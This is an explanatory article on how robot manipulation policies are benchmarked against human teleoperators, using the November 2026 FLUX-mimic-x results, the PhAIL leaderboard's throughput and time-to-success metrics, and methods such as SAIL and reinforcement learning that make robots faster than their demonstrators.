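# FLUX-mimic-x against a human teleoperator: the November 2026 robot speed tests

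## What was compared: a trained robot and a person at the controls

FLUX-mimic-x is an AI model from the Swiss company mimic robotics. In tests reported in November 2026, a robot run by the model successfully completed 3.08 tasks per minute, while a person operating a robot by remote control completed 1.83. The AI-run robot succeeded in 71.2 percent of its attempts and the person in 94.7 percent.

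The trained robot and the person at the controls were both doing robot manipulation, which means grasping objects, moving them and fitting them together. Conventional factory robots repeat fixed movements, which works as long as every part arrives in the same place. A robot like mimic's computes its movements afresh from camera images, so it can handle a part lying at an odd angle in a box. It does this with a policy, a neural network trained to turn camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into movements.

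### How a policy runs a robot

In one task that mimic and the carmaker BMW use as a benchmark, a two-armed robot has to take a car's control unit out of a box and mount it on an aluminium bracket. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous et al., 2026) describes how FLUX-mimic, a model from the same family as FLUX-mimic-x, does this. The model receives images from a fixed camera that films the workspace and two cameras on the robot's wrists. It also receives readings of the robot's current position and a written instruction to put the metal piece on the jig (a holder that keeps it in place) and the control unit on top.

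From these inputs the policy computes 20 small movements at once, a batch called an action chunk. The movements run at 15 per second, so a chunk covers about 1.3 seconds. The robot executes the first eight, about half a second's worth, and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images. This repeats until the control unit sits on the bracket or someone stops the trial.

*mimic-one* (Nava, Montesinos and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier mimic system, gives the usual reason for predicting a whole chunk of movement instead of one movement at a time: the motion is smoother, and small errors accumulate less. In the paper's notation, the policy $\pi(a_{t:t+H_a} \mid o_{t-H_o:t})$ takes recent observations $o$ and produces the actions $a$ for the next $H_a$ steps. The drawback is some delay. If the control unit slips in the robot's fingers halfway through a chunk, the remaining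 movements are still based on images from before the slip.

Each movement in a chunk from the policy is a target, such as a position for the hand. A second and much simpler program, the low-level controller, drives the motors. It compares the target with where the robot is and calculates how hard each joint should push. The controller runs much faster than the policy and makes several corrections on the way to each target.

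### The person at the controls

In teleoperation, a person supplies the targets instead, controlling the robot remotely in real time. Nava and colleagues gave their operators two ways to do this. In one, the operator wore gloves that record finger movements and steered the robot's wrist with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving things in three dimensions. In the other, the operator wore an Apple Vision Pro headset, which tracks the hands and wrists. Because human and robot hands have different proportions, software searches for the joint angles that make the lines between the robot's palm and fingertips match the operator's as closely as possible.

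Robotics companies use teleoperation for two quite separate purposes, and both matter here.

The older use of teleoperation is to produce training data. While the operator works, the system records the camera images, the robot's state and the operator's commands. Each recorded run through a task is called a demonstration. In the protocol of Nava and colleagues, the operator shuffles the starting positions of the robot and objects for each run, scatters irrelevant objects around in about half the runs, and changes the table, background or lighting roughly every 100 runs. The operator then labels each run as a success or a failure, and a second person discards any with unstable grasps or erratic motion. Collecting demonstrations this way ties up a robot, real parts and a skilled person, and Chisari and colleagues call the collection of task-specific data the dominant cost of putting learned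 policies into factories. Their own collection includes 40,098 teleoperated recordings totalling 218.9 hours, an average of just under 20 seconds each.

Testers also use teleoperation to compare a policy with a person. The person does the same tasks through a robot and is scored by the same rules, which gives a teleoperator baseline. If both use the same robot, reach, grip and motor speed are equal, so the score reflects how well each directs the machine. Nava and colleagues write that their policy learns to act as a "drop-in replacement for the teleoperator", and they mean this fairly literally. The policy trains on the targets that the operator commanded, and when it runs, it sends its own targets to the same kind of controller. A teleoperator baseline is a much lower bar than a person using bare hands, who is usually a good deal faster.

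It is also an elastic bar, because so much depends on the equipment. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleOpBench*, compared four interfaces on ten tasks, first in simulation and then on a physical robot with two arms and two dexterous hands. The interfaces were an ordinary camera that films the operator, an Apple headset, an exoskeleton worn on the arms, and a motion-capture suit with sensor gloves. Three of the harder tasks on the physical robot came out as follows, with success rates and average completion times:

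| Interface | Put a pen in a holder | Take a tomato from a lidded pot to a plate | Pass a ball from hand to hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0% | 10%, 53.3 s | 0% |
| Headset | 80%, 24.3 s | 90%, 36.3 s | 0% |
| Exoskeleton | 70%, 27.5 s | 80%, 22.4 s | 70%, 24.8 s |
| Motion-capture suit | 100%, 16.5 s | 100%, 18.0 s | 90%, 12.9 s |

Passing the ball always fails with the headset because one hand hides the other from its cameras. It works nine times out of ten with the suit, which is also the most expensive option. So a claim that a robot beat "a human operator" is hard to judge without knowing what the operator was wearing and, presumably, how much practice they had.

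### Copying the teacher, pace included

Imitation learning turns demonstrations into a policy. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training data consist of many recorded moments, each pairing what the cameras and sensors registered with what the operator commanded over the next second or so. Training adjusts the network until its predicted chunks of commands are close to the operator's, and does not reward it for finishing sooner than the operator did.

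The policy learns the operator's pace as well as the movements, because the recordings store targets at a fixed rate. Suppose an operator carries the control unit 30 centimetres in three seconds, and the system stores 15 targets per second. The demonstration then contains 45 targets, each a little under 7 millimetres from the last. A policy trained on many such runs will produce targets with about the same spacing, and a robot following them at 15 per second will also need about three seconds. If operators tend to hover over the bracket while they line up the part, the policy will probably learn to hover too.

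Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *SAIL* that demonstrations are typically slow and that policies "inherit sluggish motions" from them. Simply running the policy faster makes the arm follow its targets less accurately, so it ends up in positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy's predictions get worse.

On this account, a policy that learns purely by imitation should work at roughly the speed of the people who recorded its demonstrations. It might be a little faster, since removing bad demonstrations removes some of the fumbling, but the robot completed 3.08 tasks per minute against the teleoperator's 1.83, a gap of 68 percent. If the people who recorded the demonstrations were about as fast as the operator in the test, something else must explain most of that gap.

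### What the model knew beforehand

Because demonstrations are expensive, developers now rarely train a policy from scratch. They instead adapt a large model already trained on other data, hoping to need fewer demonstrations. The two main families of policy differ in the kind of data used for this earlier training. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, builds on a model pretrained on images and text, so it can already identify objects and interpret instructions well. A world action model builds on a model pretrained to predict video, so it can already predict, to some extent, how things move, bend and fall when touched. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) makes a commercial case for world action models, arguing that data from real robots are scarce and expensive while the supply of video is practically unlimited. Runway, which also makes video generators, calls its Praxis-1 a world action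 model. mimic calls its own version a video-action model, and FLUX-mimic builds on FLUX 3, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs that generates images, video and sound. The chip company NVIDIA ranks both families together on its RoboLab-120 leaderboard, so a policy's label doesn't affect how testers score it.

### Success rate and throughput

The success rate, which reports of the November tests call reliability, is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers have to make several choices before they can calculate it.

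Chisari and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the robot finishes the whole task. They stop the attempt and record a failure if the robot stays stuck on one stage for 30 seconds. The standard is strict because partial progress earns no credit. When they tested π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on the control unit and its bracket, the robot with dexterous hands placed the metal piece and picked up the control unit, but never fitted it precisely enough, so its success rate was zero.

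A robot's success rate also depends on whether second tries count. When Nava and colleagues let their robot correct its own mistakes, it succeeded at picking up bread loaves and placing them in a box 93.3 percent of the time. When they counted any error as a failure, the same robot's success rate on this task was 26.6 percentage points lower.

Chisari and colleagues gave each policy 20 attempts on most tasks, so one extra failure lowers its success rate on a task by five percentage points. A difference of a few points means more on NVIDIA's leaderboard, which uses 1,200 attempts per policy, ten at each of 120 tasks.

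Throughput is the number of successful tasks completed per unit of time. It combines speed and success rate:

$$\text{throughput} = \text{attempts per hour} \times \text{success rate}$$

If Anna makes 100 attempts an hour to put parts into fixtures and 95 succeed, her success rate is 95 percent and her throughput is 95 parts an hour. If Ben makes 200 attempts an hour and 140 succeed, his success rate is only 70 percent, but his throughput is 140 parts an hour. Ben is the better worker if all that counts is the number of parts in fixtures at the end of the shift.

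But Ben also fails 60 times an hour, and Anna fails five times. Suppose each failure cancels out the value of $c$ successful parts, because someone has to pick up the dropped part or because it is now scrap. Ben's hour is then worth $140 - 60c$ and Anna's $95 - 5c$. The two are equal when $c$ is about 0.8, and Anna is ahead when $c$ is higher. So if every failed attempt ruins a part that would otherwise have counted as a success, $c$ is 1 and Anna wins by 90 to 80.

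Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues build this concern into their main measure, throughput-with-regret, which rewards quick successes and subtracts the same penalty for every failure. A failure lowers plain throughput only through the time the attempt used up, so a robot that fails quickly and moves on loses very little.

People at the controls face the same trade-off between speed and reliability. In Li and colleagues' tomato task, operators with the exoskeleton were faster than those with the headset but failed more often. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the exoskeleton gives about 2.1 successful tasks per minute and the headset about 1.5. The exoskeleton could still be the worse tool if the 20 percent of its attempts that fail damage the tomato.

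## Measuring robots against human operators, up to spring 2026

Most robotics papers report how often a robot completes a task within a time limit, not its throughput. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 papers on robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 10 to 20 attempts per condition was typical, so the 20 per task that Chisari and colleagues used is normal for the field. None of the 13 papers gave confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the measured one.

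With few attempts, a measured success rate can be far from the true rate. A policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts has a measured success rate of 70 percent and a 95 percent confidence interval from 48 to 86 percent. Narrowing the interval to five points either side takes about 380 attempts. To show reliably that one policy beats another by five points, testers would need 600 to 1,500 attempts with each. Arkhangelskiy names one recent exception, a study by the Toyota Research Institute with at least 50 attempts per condition and proper statistics. In most other published tables, a gap of a few points could easily be luck.

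Scoring against the time limit also loses information about speed. If the limit is 30 seconds, a robot that places a part in 4 seconds gets the same credit as one that takes 29, and one that takes 31 gets none. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that testers report the limit and how they treated retries and human help.

Success rate was a sensible measure while robots failed at most tasks, because speed hardly matters when a robot rarely succeeds. Robots still fail at most varied, unfamiliar tasks. In *RoboColosseum* (2026), a large evaluation on real robots from November, no system had a success rate above 13 percent in any task category.

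### What a factory needs to know

Speed and reliability matter a great deal to a factory, where "the same operation runs hundreds of times per shift", as the founder of Positronic Robotics writes in *Is Physical AI Ready?*. Managers there already judge machines by two numbers. Units per hour, or throughput, determines how many robots a line needs. Mean time between failures or assists is how long a robot works before it fails or a person has to step in, and it determines how many people must stand by. If someone has to step in every few minutes, "you've just added a babysitter", as Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* puts it, and the factory has saved no labour.

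A success rate alone does not give a robot's speed or the time between its failures. If a robot gets faster but its success rate stays the same, it fails sooner. At a 95 percent success rate, a robot making 20 attempts an hour fails once an hour on average, while one making 330 attempts an hour fails about every three and a half minutes.

The two numbers together still leave out a good deal. Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that evaluation should cover the robot, the site and the people around it as one system, and continue after conditions change.

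### PhAIL

On 31 March 2026, Positronic launched PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, to measure units per hour and time between failures on a real robot. Robotics and Automation News (2026) said the aim was to bring robot tests closer to how companies already assess automation.

The robot is a Franka Research 3, a single arm common in research laboratories, with a two-finger gripper. It has one camera over its shoulder and another on its wrist. A staff member fills a bin with wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries, and the robot has to move them one by one into a second bin. It gets 30 seconds per item, so a typical run of eight items lasts up to four minutes.

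Software picks at random which policy runs next, and the supervisor doesn't know which one it is. The supervisor may intervene only by triggering a safety stop, for instance when the robot pushes a bin off the table. Positronic publishes the video and sensor readings of every run, so outsiders can check the scores.

Arkhangelskiy, who founded Positronic, considers this random rotation the most valuable part of the protocol. Between runs, the staff sometimes moved the over-the-shoulder camera to the side opposite the bin being emptied, so that one bin partly hid the other. With the camera there, the share of items that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 moved fell from 58 to 36 percent, while the share for π0.5, the VLA from Physical Intelligence, fell only from 51 to 45 percent. If Positronic had tested one policy on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the camera had been moved in between, its position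 could have determined which policy scored higher.

Besides π0.5 and GR00T, Positronic tested SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA from Hugging Face, and ACT, an older and simpler policy that had to learn the task without the others' pretraining on robot data. None of the four could do the job without task-specific training. Positronic trained them all on the same teleoperated demonstrations, about 13 hours in the paper's version of the dataset, and used each developer's default settings. These were the scores at launch, along with those of a person moving the items through the same robot and a person using bare hands:

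| | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, teleoperating | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

Positronic summed this up by saying that the best model runs at 5 percent of human throughput. That figure compares the robot with a person using bare hands (64 divided by 1,331 is 4.8 percent), so it would take 21 such robots to keep up with one person. The same robot reaches 19 percent of the teleoperator's throughput. Comparing the 5 percent with a later result against a teleoperator would therefore overstate the progress in between by a factor of four.

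Positronic writes that the best model needs an operator's intervention every four minutes, but that figure is probably closer to the average time until something goes wrong, slowness included, than to the time until someone has to walk over. Safety stops ended only about one in 24 of π0.5's runs. Running out of time is by far the most common way for a run to end, and Arkhangelskiy's formula for the measure also counts an item the robot fails to place in time as a failure. However, a robot stuck on a pair of scissors would need help in a real warehouse too.

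Positronic also found that the policies did best on the items with the most demonstrations. On average, the four policies moved 50 percent of the spoons, which had 340 minutes of demonstrations, and 27 percent of the batteries, which had 134 minutes. But with only four kinds of item, it is hard to tell whether the extra data helped or spoons are just easier to pick up.

*Introducing PhAIL* also describes the gap to human performance as the state of "the entire field", which goes too far because Positronic had tested only publicly available models with default training. A week later, the company Generalist announced a proprietary model with what it called production-level success rates, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026).

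On 28 April, PhAIL's founder repeated its headline figures of 5 percent and four minutes in the slides for a talk, *Nebius Build Berlin* (Arkhangelsky, 2026), and promised a two-armed robot and more tasks. Positronic ran another blind test on a real arm in September. According to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), FLUX 3 Action, a world action model from Black Forest Labs, succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. These counts don't measure speed relative to a person, and the gap between 28 and 27 is no evidence that FLUX 3 Action is more reliable than Cosmos 3 Nano. But the lead over π0.5 is too large to be luck, which suggests that the best open models became much more reliable between spring and autumn.

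### From a curve to a score

Arkhangelskiy's paper, which followed the launch in May, replaces the success rate with a curve. For every item, the clock starts when the robot has placed the previous one and stops when it places this one. Call that time $T$. The time-to-success curve gives the share of items placed within $t$ seconds, for every $t$:

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

The height of the curve at 30 seconds is the success rate with a 30-second limit. The curve reaches one half at the median time. If the robot drops an item out of reach or triggers a safety stop, Arkhangelskiy sets $T$ to infinity, because that item will never arrive. If a policy loses 5 percent of its items, its curve therefore levels off at 95 percent.

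Items still unplaced when time runs out are harder to handle. If the robot has been working on a towel for 50 seconds when the run ends, we know only that the towel would have taken more than 50 seconds. Arkhangelskiy uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimator counts the towel among the items in progress up to 50 seconds, then drops it from the calculation instead of counting it as a failure.

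To turn the curve into a score, Arkhangelskiy computes the average time per item and enters 240 seconds for any item that takes longer or never arrives. Statisticians call this the restricted mean survival time, or RMST:

$$\text{RMST} = \int_0^{240} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

Human-relative throughput, the main score in the paper, is the teleoperator's average divided by the policy's:

$$\text{HRT} = \frac{\text{RMST}_{\text{teleoperator}}}{\text{RMST}_{\text{policy}}}$$

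The teleoperator averaged 10.5 seconds per item and π0.5 averaged 77.7, so π0.5 worked at 13.5 percent of the teleoperator's speed. The paper's figure is 13.8 percent because Arkhangelskiy averages the separate ratios for spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. GR00T scored 13.3 percent, ACT 10.5 percent and SmolVLA 6.4 percent.

These scores are lower than the 19 percent from the launch figures, probably in large part because each lost item counts as 240 seconds. If a robot places nine items out of ten in 20 seconds each and knocks the tenth off the table, its average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 240 = 42 seconds, more than double the time for a placed item, and its human-relative throughput is 25 percent. With a cap of 60 seconds instead of 240, the average would be 24 seconds and the score 44 percent. The cap is therefore a penalty for failure, and whoever chooses it decides how much a lost item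 lowers the score.

Even with the cap fixed, the top policy depends on the score. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51 percent, against 47 for π0.5 and 44 for ACT). π0.5 has the highest human-relative throughput. ACT would most often beat the teleoperator to a single item, about 13 percent of the time, against 10 percent for π0.5. ACT is quick when a grasp goes well and does worse on the rest, so its curve starts above the others and later falls below them.

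All four policies fell furthest behind the teleoperator on their slowest items. This helps explain why even the best one took seven times as long per item, when a policy that imitates its operators should work at about their pace. If it had lagged only because its movements were slow, it would have lagged by a similar factor on every item. The pattern looks more like a robot that moves at a reasonable speed but keeps missing its grasp and trying again. If that is right, a policy could get much closer to a teleoperator's pace by missing fewer grasps, without moving any faster, although surpassing the teleoperator takes other methods.

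### Telling close policies apart

The curves also help testers distinguish two similar policies with fewer runs. For example, two robots might each place half their items within 30 seconds, but one usually takes 8 seconds per successful placement and the other 25. Their success rates at 30 seconds are equal, so more attempts won't separate them on that measure, but their curves are far apart at 10 seconds.

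Arkhangelskiy measures this with a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each kind of item, the test takes the largest vertical gap between the two policies' curves, and the final statistic is the average of the four gaps:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{o=1}^{4} \max_t \left| F_o^{(a)}(t) - F_o^{(b)}(t) \right|$$

To test whether luck could produce a gap that large, Arkhangelskiy pools the runs of both policies, draws two random groups from the pool, measures the gap between them and repeats this many times. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the two policies do, the difference is probably real. It may still be unclear which policy is better, since the curves can cross. Deciding that requires a score such as human-relative throughput.

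Arkhangelskiy then drew smaller and smaller samples from PhAIL's own data to find how few runs the test needed. With 25 runs per kind of item, the test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80 percent of the time, and with 30 runs it did the same for π0.5 and ACT. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds did not detect either difference that often, even with 30 runs. π0.5 and GR00T performed too similarly for any of the methods to distinguish them reliably, and Arkhangelskiy estimates that doing so would take about 45 runs per kind of item.

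The paper estimates a roughly thirtyfold saving over the 600 to 1,500 attempts that a comparison of success rates would need. This estimate is generous to the new method because those 600 to 1,500 attempts are for detecting a five-point difference in success rate, while the curves of the three closest pairs were 12 to 18 points apart at their widest. Each PhAIL run also contributes about 4.4 timed items, so 25 runs provide about 110 measurements, though items from the same run tend to resemble each other. Arkhangelskiy notes that the multiplier depends on the comparison chosen. The resampling is better evidence because it applied both methods to the same data.

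### Why the person at the controls is slow

Human scores help readers interpret a policy's score, but the test for telling policies apart does not use them. The interpretation depends heavily on which human score the tester picks. In PhAIL, the bare-handed person needed 2.7 seconds per item and the teleoperator needed almost 11.

Delay accounts for some of this. The operator's movement has to pass through a tracking device, software and motors before the arm follows, and the operator sees the result later still. People tend to cope by moving a little, waiting to see what happened and moving again. They also see less, because a camera image gives a poor sense of depth, and the arm or gripper often blocks the view of an operator looking directly at the robot. Many teleoperation systems also pass back little or no sense of contact. Someone picking up a battery with their fingers can feel at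 once whether it is slipping, but with these systems the operator has to watch the gripper close and check that the battery comes up with it.

Part of the fourfold difference in PhAIL's figures comes from the arm itself, since the Franka has one gripper with two fingers and the bare-handed person has two hands with ten fingers. The figures don't separate the effect of the arm from the effect of steering it.

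The operator's level of practice also affects the comparison. *How Surgeons Master Robots* (Nandi, 2026) describes research on the learning curve of surgeons who operate through robots, in which task complexity affects how well they retain the skill. A teleoperator in their first week is presumably much easier to beat than one in their second year.

### Which person to compare with

The case for the teleoperator baseline is that it holds the hardware fixed. Together with the bare-handed baseline, it also splits PhAIL's 5 percent into two parts:

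$$\frac{64}{1331} = \frac{64}{330} \times \frac{330}{1331} \approx 0.19 \times 0.25$$

The policy works at about a fifth of the speed of a person teleoperating the same robot, and that person works at about a quarter of their bare-handed speed. Developers can try to narrow the first gap with better training. Narrowing the second requires a better arm, gripper or control system.

A robot's speed as a fraction of a teleoperator's is also easier to compare across laboratories than its raw speed. PhAIL's teleoperator placed 5.5 items a minute, while the one in the November test completed 1.83 tasks a minute, a gap that reflects the tasks more than the operators. Dividing by the teleoperator's speed removes some of the difference in difficulty, because an awkward object slows both the person and the policy, though not always by the same factor.

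A teleoperator's commands go through a headset, a glove or a second arm, while a policy sends its commands straight to the controller. A policy can therefore beat a teleoperator because the interface is bad. Li and colleagues' results show how much interfaces differ, and Positronic's software alone lets operators steer with a phone, a virtual-reality headset or a second arm.

The more basic objection is that warehouses employ people to move items by hand, not by teleoperation, and a manager deciding whether to buy a robot will compare it with those workers. The robot doesn't have to match their hourly speed, because it can work through the night. At PhAIL's rates, a person working with bare hands would move 10,648 items in eight hours, though few would keep up that pace for a whole shift. π0.5 would move 1,536 in 24 hours, before subtracting time lost to stops. A robot as fast as the teleoperator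 would move 7,920 in 24 hours, so a robot running day and night would have to be about a third faster than the teleoperator to match the worker's eight-hour total.

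## How a robot can work faster than the person who taught it

A policy doesn't have the delays and poor views that slow a teleoperator down, so it could work faster with the same arm. One way to speed it up is to send the arm the same targets more often. Sending the 45 targets for carrying the control unit at 30 per second instead of 15 should cut the carry from three seconds to one and a half. In practice, Kim, Kim and Lim report in *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed* that simply raising the frequency "leads to significant state errors and task failure".

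### Why faster playback fails

Moving along the same path at twice the speed takes four times the acceleration. A controller that kept the arm close to its targets at the original speed now lets the arm fall behind and cut corners, so the camera images no longer match those in the demonstrations.

Speed also affects physical contact. At double speed, a part hits its fixture with four times the kinetic energy, and a grip that held during a slow lift may slip during a fast one. In one simulated task, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues saw the robot accidentally throw a can out of its workspace.

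The computing delay also matters more at higher speeds, because the robot covers more ground before new commands arrive. For π0.5, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured 76 milliseconds to compute a chunk, plus 10 to 20 for the network, so 100 milliseconds is a realistic round figure. The operator in the example carried the control unit at 10 centimetres per second, and at that speed the gripper travels 1 centimetre during the delay. At three times the speed it travels

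$$30\ \text{cm/s} \times 0.1\ \text{s} = 3\ \text{cm}.$$

The new commands are therefore based on an image taken before the robot moved the last 3 centimetres, which is harmless in mid-air but a serious problem just above the bracket.

Some of the loss is unrelated to learning. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, simulated a humanoid robot that picks up a small parcel, turns it and inserts it into a holder with a centimetre of clearance on each side. They scripted the task with fixed waypoints, then sped up everything after the grasp. The script succeeded in 63 of 64 attempts at normal speed, 58 at double speed, 19 at two and a half times normal speed and one at triple speed.

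They also trained ACT, the older type of policy that Positronic tested, on 297 successful runs of the script, at speeds from half to double the normal speed. In the main comparison, both the script and the policy succeeded every time at normal speed. At double speed the script succeeded 84 percent of the time and the policy 53 percent, mostly because the policy misaligned the parcel during insertion. Unfamiliar images can't explain these failures, because the policy received exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images. Training on fast demonstrations alone didn't prevent them either.

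Running faster raises throughput only if accuracy doesn't fall too much. A full attempt takes 14.1 seconds at normal speed and still takes 10.2 at double speed because the grasp is not sped up. At double speed, the script's throughput rises from about 4.3 to 4.9 parcels per minute despite the failures, while the policy's falls from 4.3 to 3.1.

### SAIL, step by step

Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues developed SAIL (Speed Adaptation for Imitation Learning) at Georgia Tech. SAIL leaves the demonstrations at their original speed and changes how the robot executes what it learned from them. It has four components.

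One change is to the targets the policy learns from. People usually teleoperate through a soft controller, which is comfortable to steer but lets the arm trail behind their commands. To bring the gripper to a cup, an operator might command a point two centimetres past it. A policy that copies these commands also copies the two-centimetre offset, which is right only for that controller at that speed. SAIL trains the policy on the positions the arm actually reached and uses a stiffer controller that follows its targets closely. When the team went back to commanded positions, the success rate fell by 55 percent on a simulated task that requires fitting a square nut over a peg.

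A stiff controller also follows bad targets closely, so successive chunks have to join up smoothly. SAIL uses a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a chunk of movements by removing noise step by step. Two chunks computed half a second apart may take different routes to the same cup, and the arm jerks when it switches between them. SAIL's error-adaptive guidance therefore makes two noise estimates at each step. One, $\varepsilon_{\text{free}}$, ignores the previous chunk, and the other, $\varepsilon_{\text{cont}}$, assumes that the new chunk continues it. SAIL combines them:

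$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{free}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{cont}} - \varepsilon_{\text{free}})$$

A positive $w$ pulls the new chunk towards the old plan. If the arm has strayed too far from that plan, continuing it would make things worse, so SAIL sets $w$ to zero and lets the policy plan afresh.

SAIL also varies the speed within a task. It slows down when the gripper is about to open or close, or when the policy detects intricate movement, and speeds up for the rest. Without these speed changes, success rates fell by up to 31 percent on the nut task and on a task of putting away a mug.

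The last component deals with the computing delay. The robot keeps executing the old chunk until the new one arrives, then skips any new movements whose time has already passed. This sets a limit on speed, because the robot must not run out of movements while it waits. If a chunk contains $H_p$ movements, $H_c$ of them are reserved for joining it to the next chunk, and the delay is $\delta_{\text{delay}}$, then the time per movement has to satisfy

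$$\delta > \frac{\delta_{\text{delay}}}{H_p - H_c}.$$

With 24 movements, 4 of them reserved, and a delay of 200 milliseconds, each movement must take more than 10 milliseconds. If the demonstrations used 50 milliseconds per movement, the robot can't go more than five times as fast as the demonstrations, even if its motors could.

### What happened to SAIL's success rates

In simulation, the team compared SAIL with the same kind of policy at normal speed on five tasks. SAIL's success rate stayed within five percentage points of that policy's on every task and was slightly higher on two. The team also compared SAIL with a policy that was simply sped up, a sped-up policy that picks chunks consistent with the last one, and two methods that merge small movements into larger ones. Simply speeding up the policy cut its success rate on the nut task from 83 to 55 percent. SAIL succeeded 86 percent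 of the time on that task, but by running only 1.2 times as fast as the demonstrations.

The reported fourfold speedup comes from the easiest task, lifting an object, where SAIL succeeded every time. The team had removed the simulated arm's torque limits to keep them from restricting its speed, so a real arm might not be able to accelerate as fast.

The team tested SAIL on two real robot setups, a single Franka arm and a pair of UR5 arms. Each method had ten attempts at each of seven tasks, and both methods were set to run at up to five times normal speed. The speeds below are for the average successful attempt, relative to the average demonstration. A person recorded the demonstrations by teleoperation with a virtual-reality headset. The last column multiplies SAIL's speed by its success rate.

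| Task | Simply sped up: success, speed | SAIL: success, speed | SAIL: speed × success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 10%, 1.9× | 40%, 1.8× | 0.7 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 90%, 2.3× | 70%, 3.3× | 2.3 |
| Put a bowl in an oven | 90%, 2.3× | 100%, 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 10%, 2.1× | 30%, 2.2× | 0.7 |
| Put fruit on a plate | 60%, 1.7× | 80%, 2.7× | 2.1 |
| Pack chicken | 40%, 1.3× | 90%, 2.3× | 2.1 |
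| Serve a peach with two arms | 40%, 1.4× | 70%, 2.4× | 1.7 |

The abstract's "up to 3.2×" comes from the whiteboard task, the only one where SAIL succeeded less often than the simply sped-up policy (70 percent against 90). The team suspects that the stiff controller works poorly under the sustained pressure of wiping, but with ten attempts each, the difference could also be luck. Over all seven tasks, SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts and the sped-up policy in 34, which is better evidence that SAIL helps.

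The table has no normal-speed run, so it doesn't show how much the extra speed reduced the success rate on real robots. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and the demonstrator never fails, the last column gives the robot's throughput relative to the demonstrator's. The robot would then complete more successful runs per hour than the demonstrator on five of the seven tasks, and fewer on cups and T-shirts. On four of the five tasks where it completes more, it would also fail more often than the demonstrator, as FLUX-mimic-x did in November.

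### Faster demonstrations

Developers can also speed up the demonstrations. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) trains an ordinary policy and measures how uncertain it is about each next movement. When uncertainty is high, many movements would work and precision probably matters little, so the method speeds up those parts of the demonstrations most and trains a new policy on the result. The new policies ran up to three times as fast without failing more often. Some succeeded more often, which the paper attributes to making fewer decisions per task.

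If all the recordings are slow, it is partly guesswork how fast each part of a task should go. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) bases the timing on recordings of people working with their own hands. It matches each phase of a robot demonstration to the same phase in those recordings, then changes the robot's timing to fit. For example, a person may move quickly towards a cup and slow down to grasp it, and the policy learns that timing with the robot's own movements.

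### Learning speed from the robot's own attempts

All these methods largely keep the demonstrated movements, whereas reinforcement learning lets a robot find other ones. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely. Developers usually discount later rewards, which favors speed. With a discount of 1 percent per step, for example, a success after 66 steps is worth 0.52 of the full reward, and one after 146 steps is worth 0.23.

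In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a VLA this way with a method called RECAP. The robot works on a task, a person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to estimate from the camera images how much longer the task will take. RECAP marks an action as good if it brings success closer than that network predicted. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their marks, and when it runs, it is prompted to produce good ones.

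On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Fewer failures can explain only part of the throughput gain. If failures fell from 40 to 20 percent, for example, throughput would rise by only a third, so the robot would also have to make about one and a half times as many attempts per hour to double it. Speed and reliability improved together, probably because a robot that fumbles less loses less time and drops fewer things.

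Physical Intelligence's later method is cheaper and concentrates on the hardest few seconds of a task. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the large VLA unchanged and train it to supply a compact summary of what it has computed from the images. A small network, the actor, reads this summary along with the chunk $\tilde a$ that the VLA proposes, and outputs an edited chunk $a$. Another small network, the critic, estimates the value $Q$ of the edited chunk, meaning how likely and how soon success would follow. Training pushes the actor to maximise

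$$Q(x, a) - \beta \,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the summary plus the robot's position. The second term penalises straying from the VLA's proposal, so the robot explores small variations of something that already half works instead of flailing about.

One task in Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) was plugging in an Ethernet cable. At 50 steps per second, the median insertion phase lasted 228 steps (4.6 seconds) for the original VLA, 146 steps (2.9 seconds) for human teleoperators and 66 steps (1.3 seconds) after reinforcement learning. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every teleoperated demonstration. Training took two hours, of which the robot spent 15 minutes practising.

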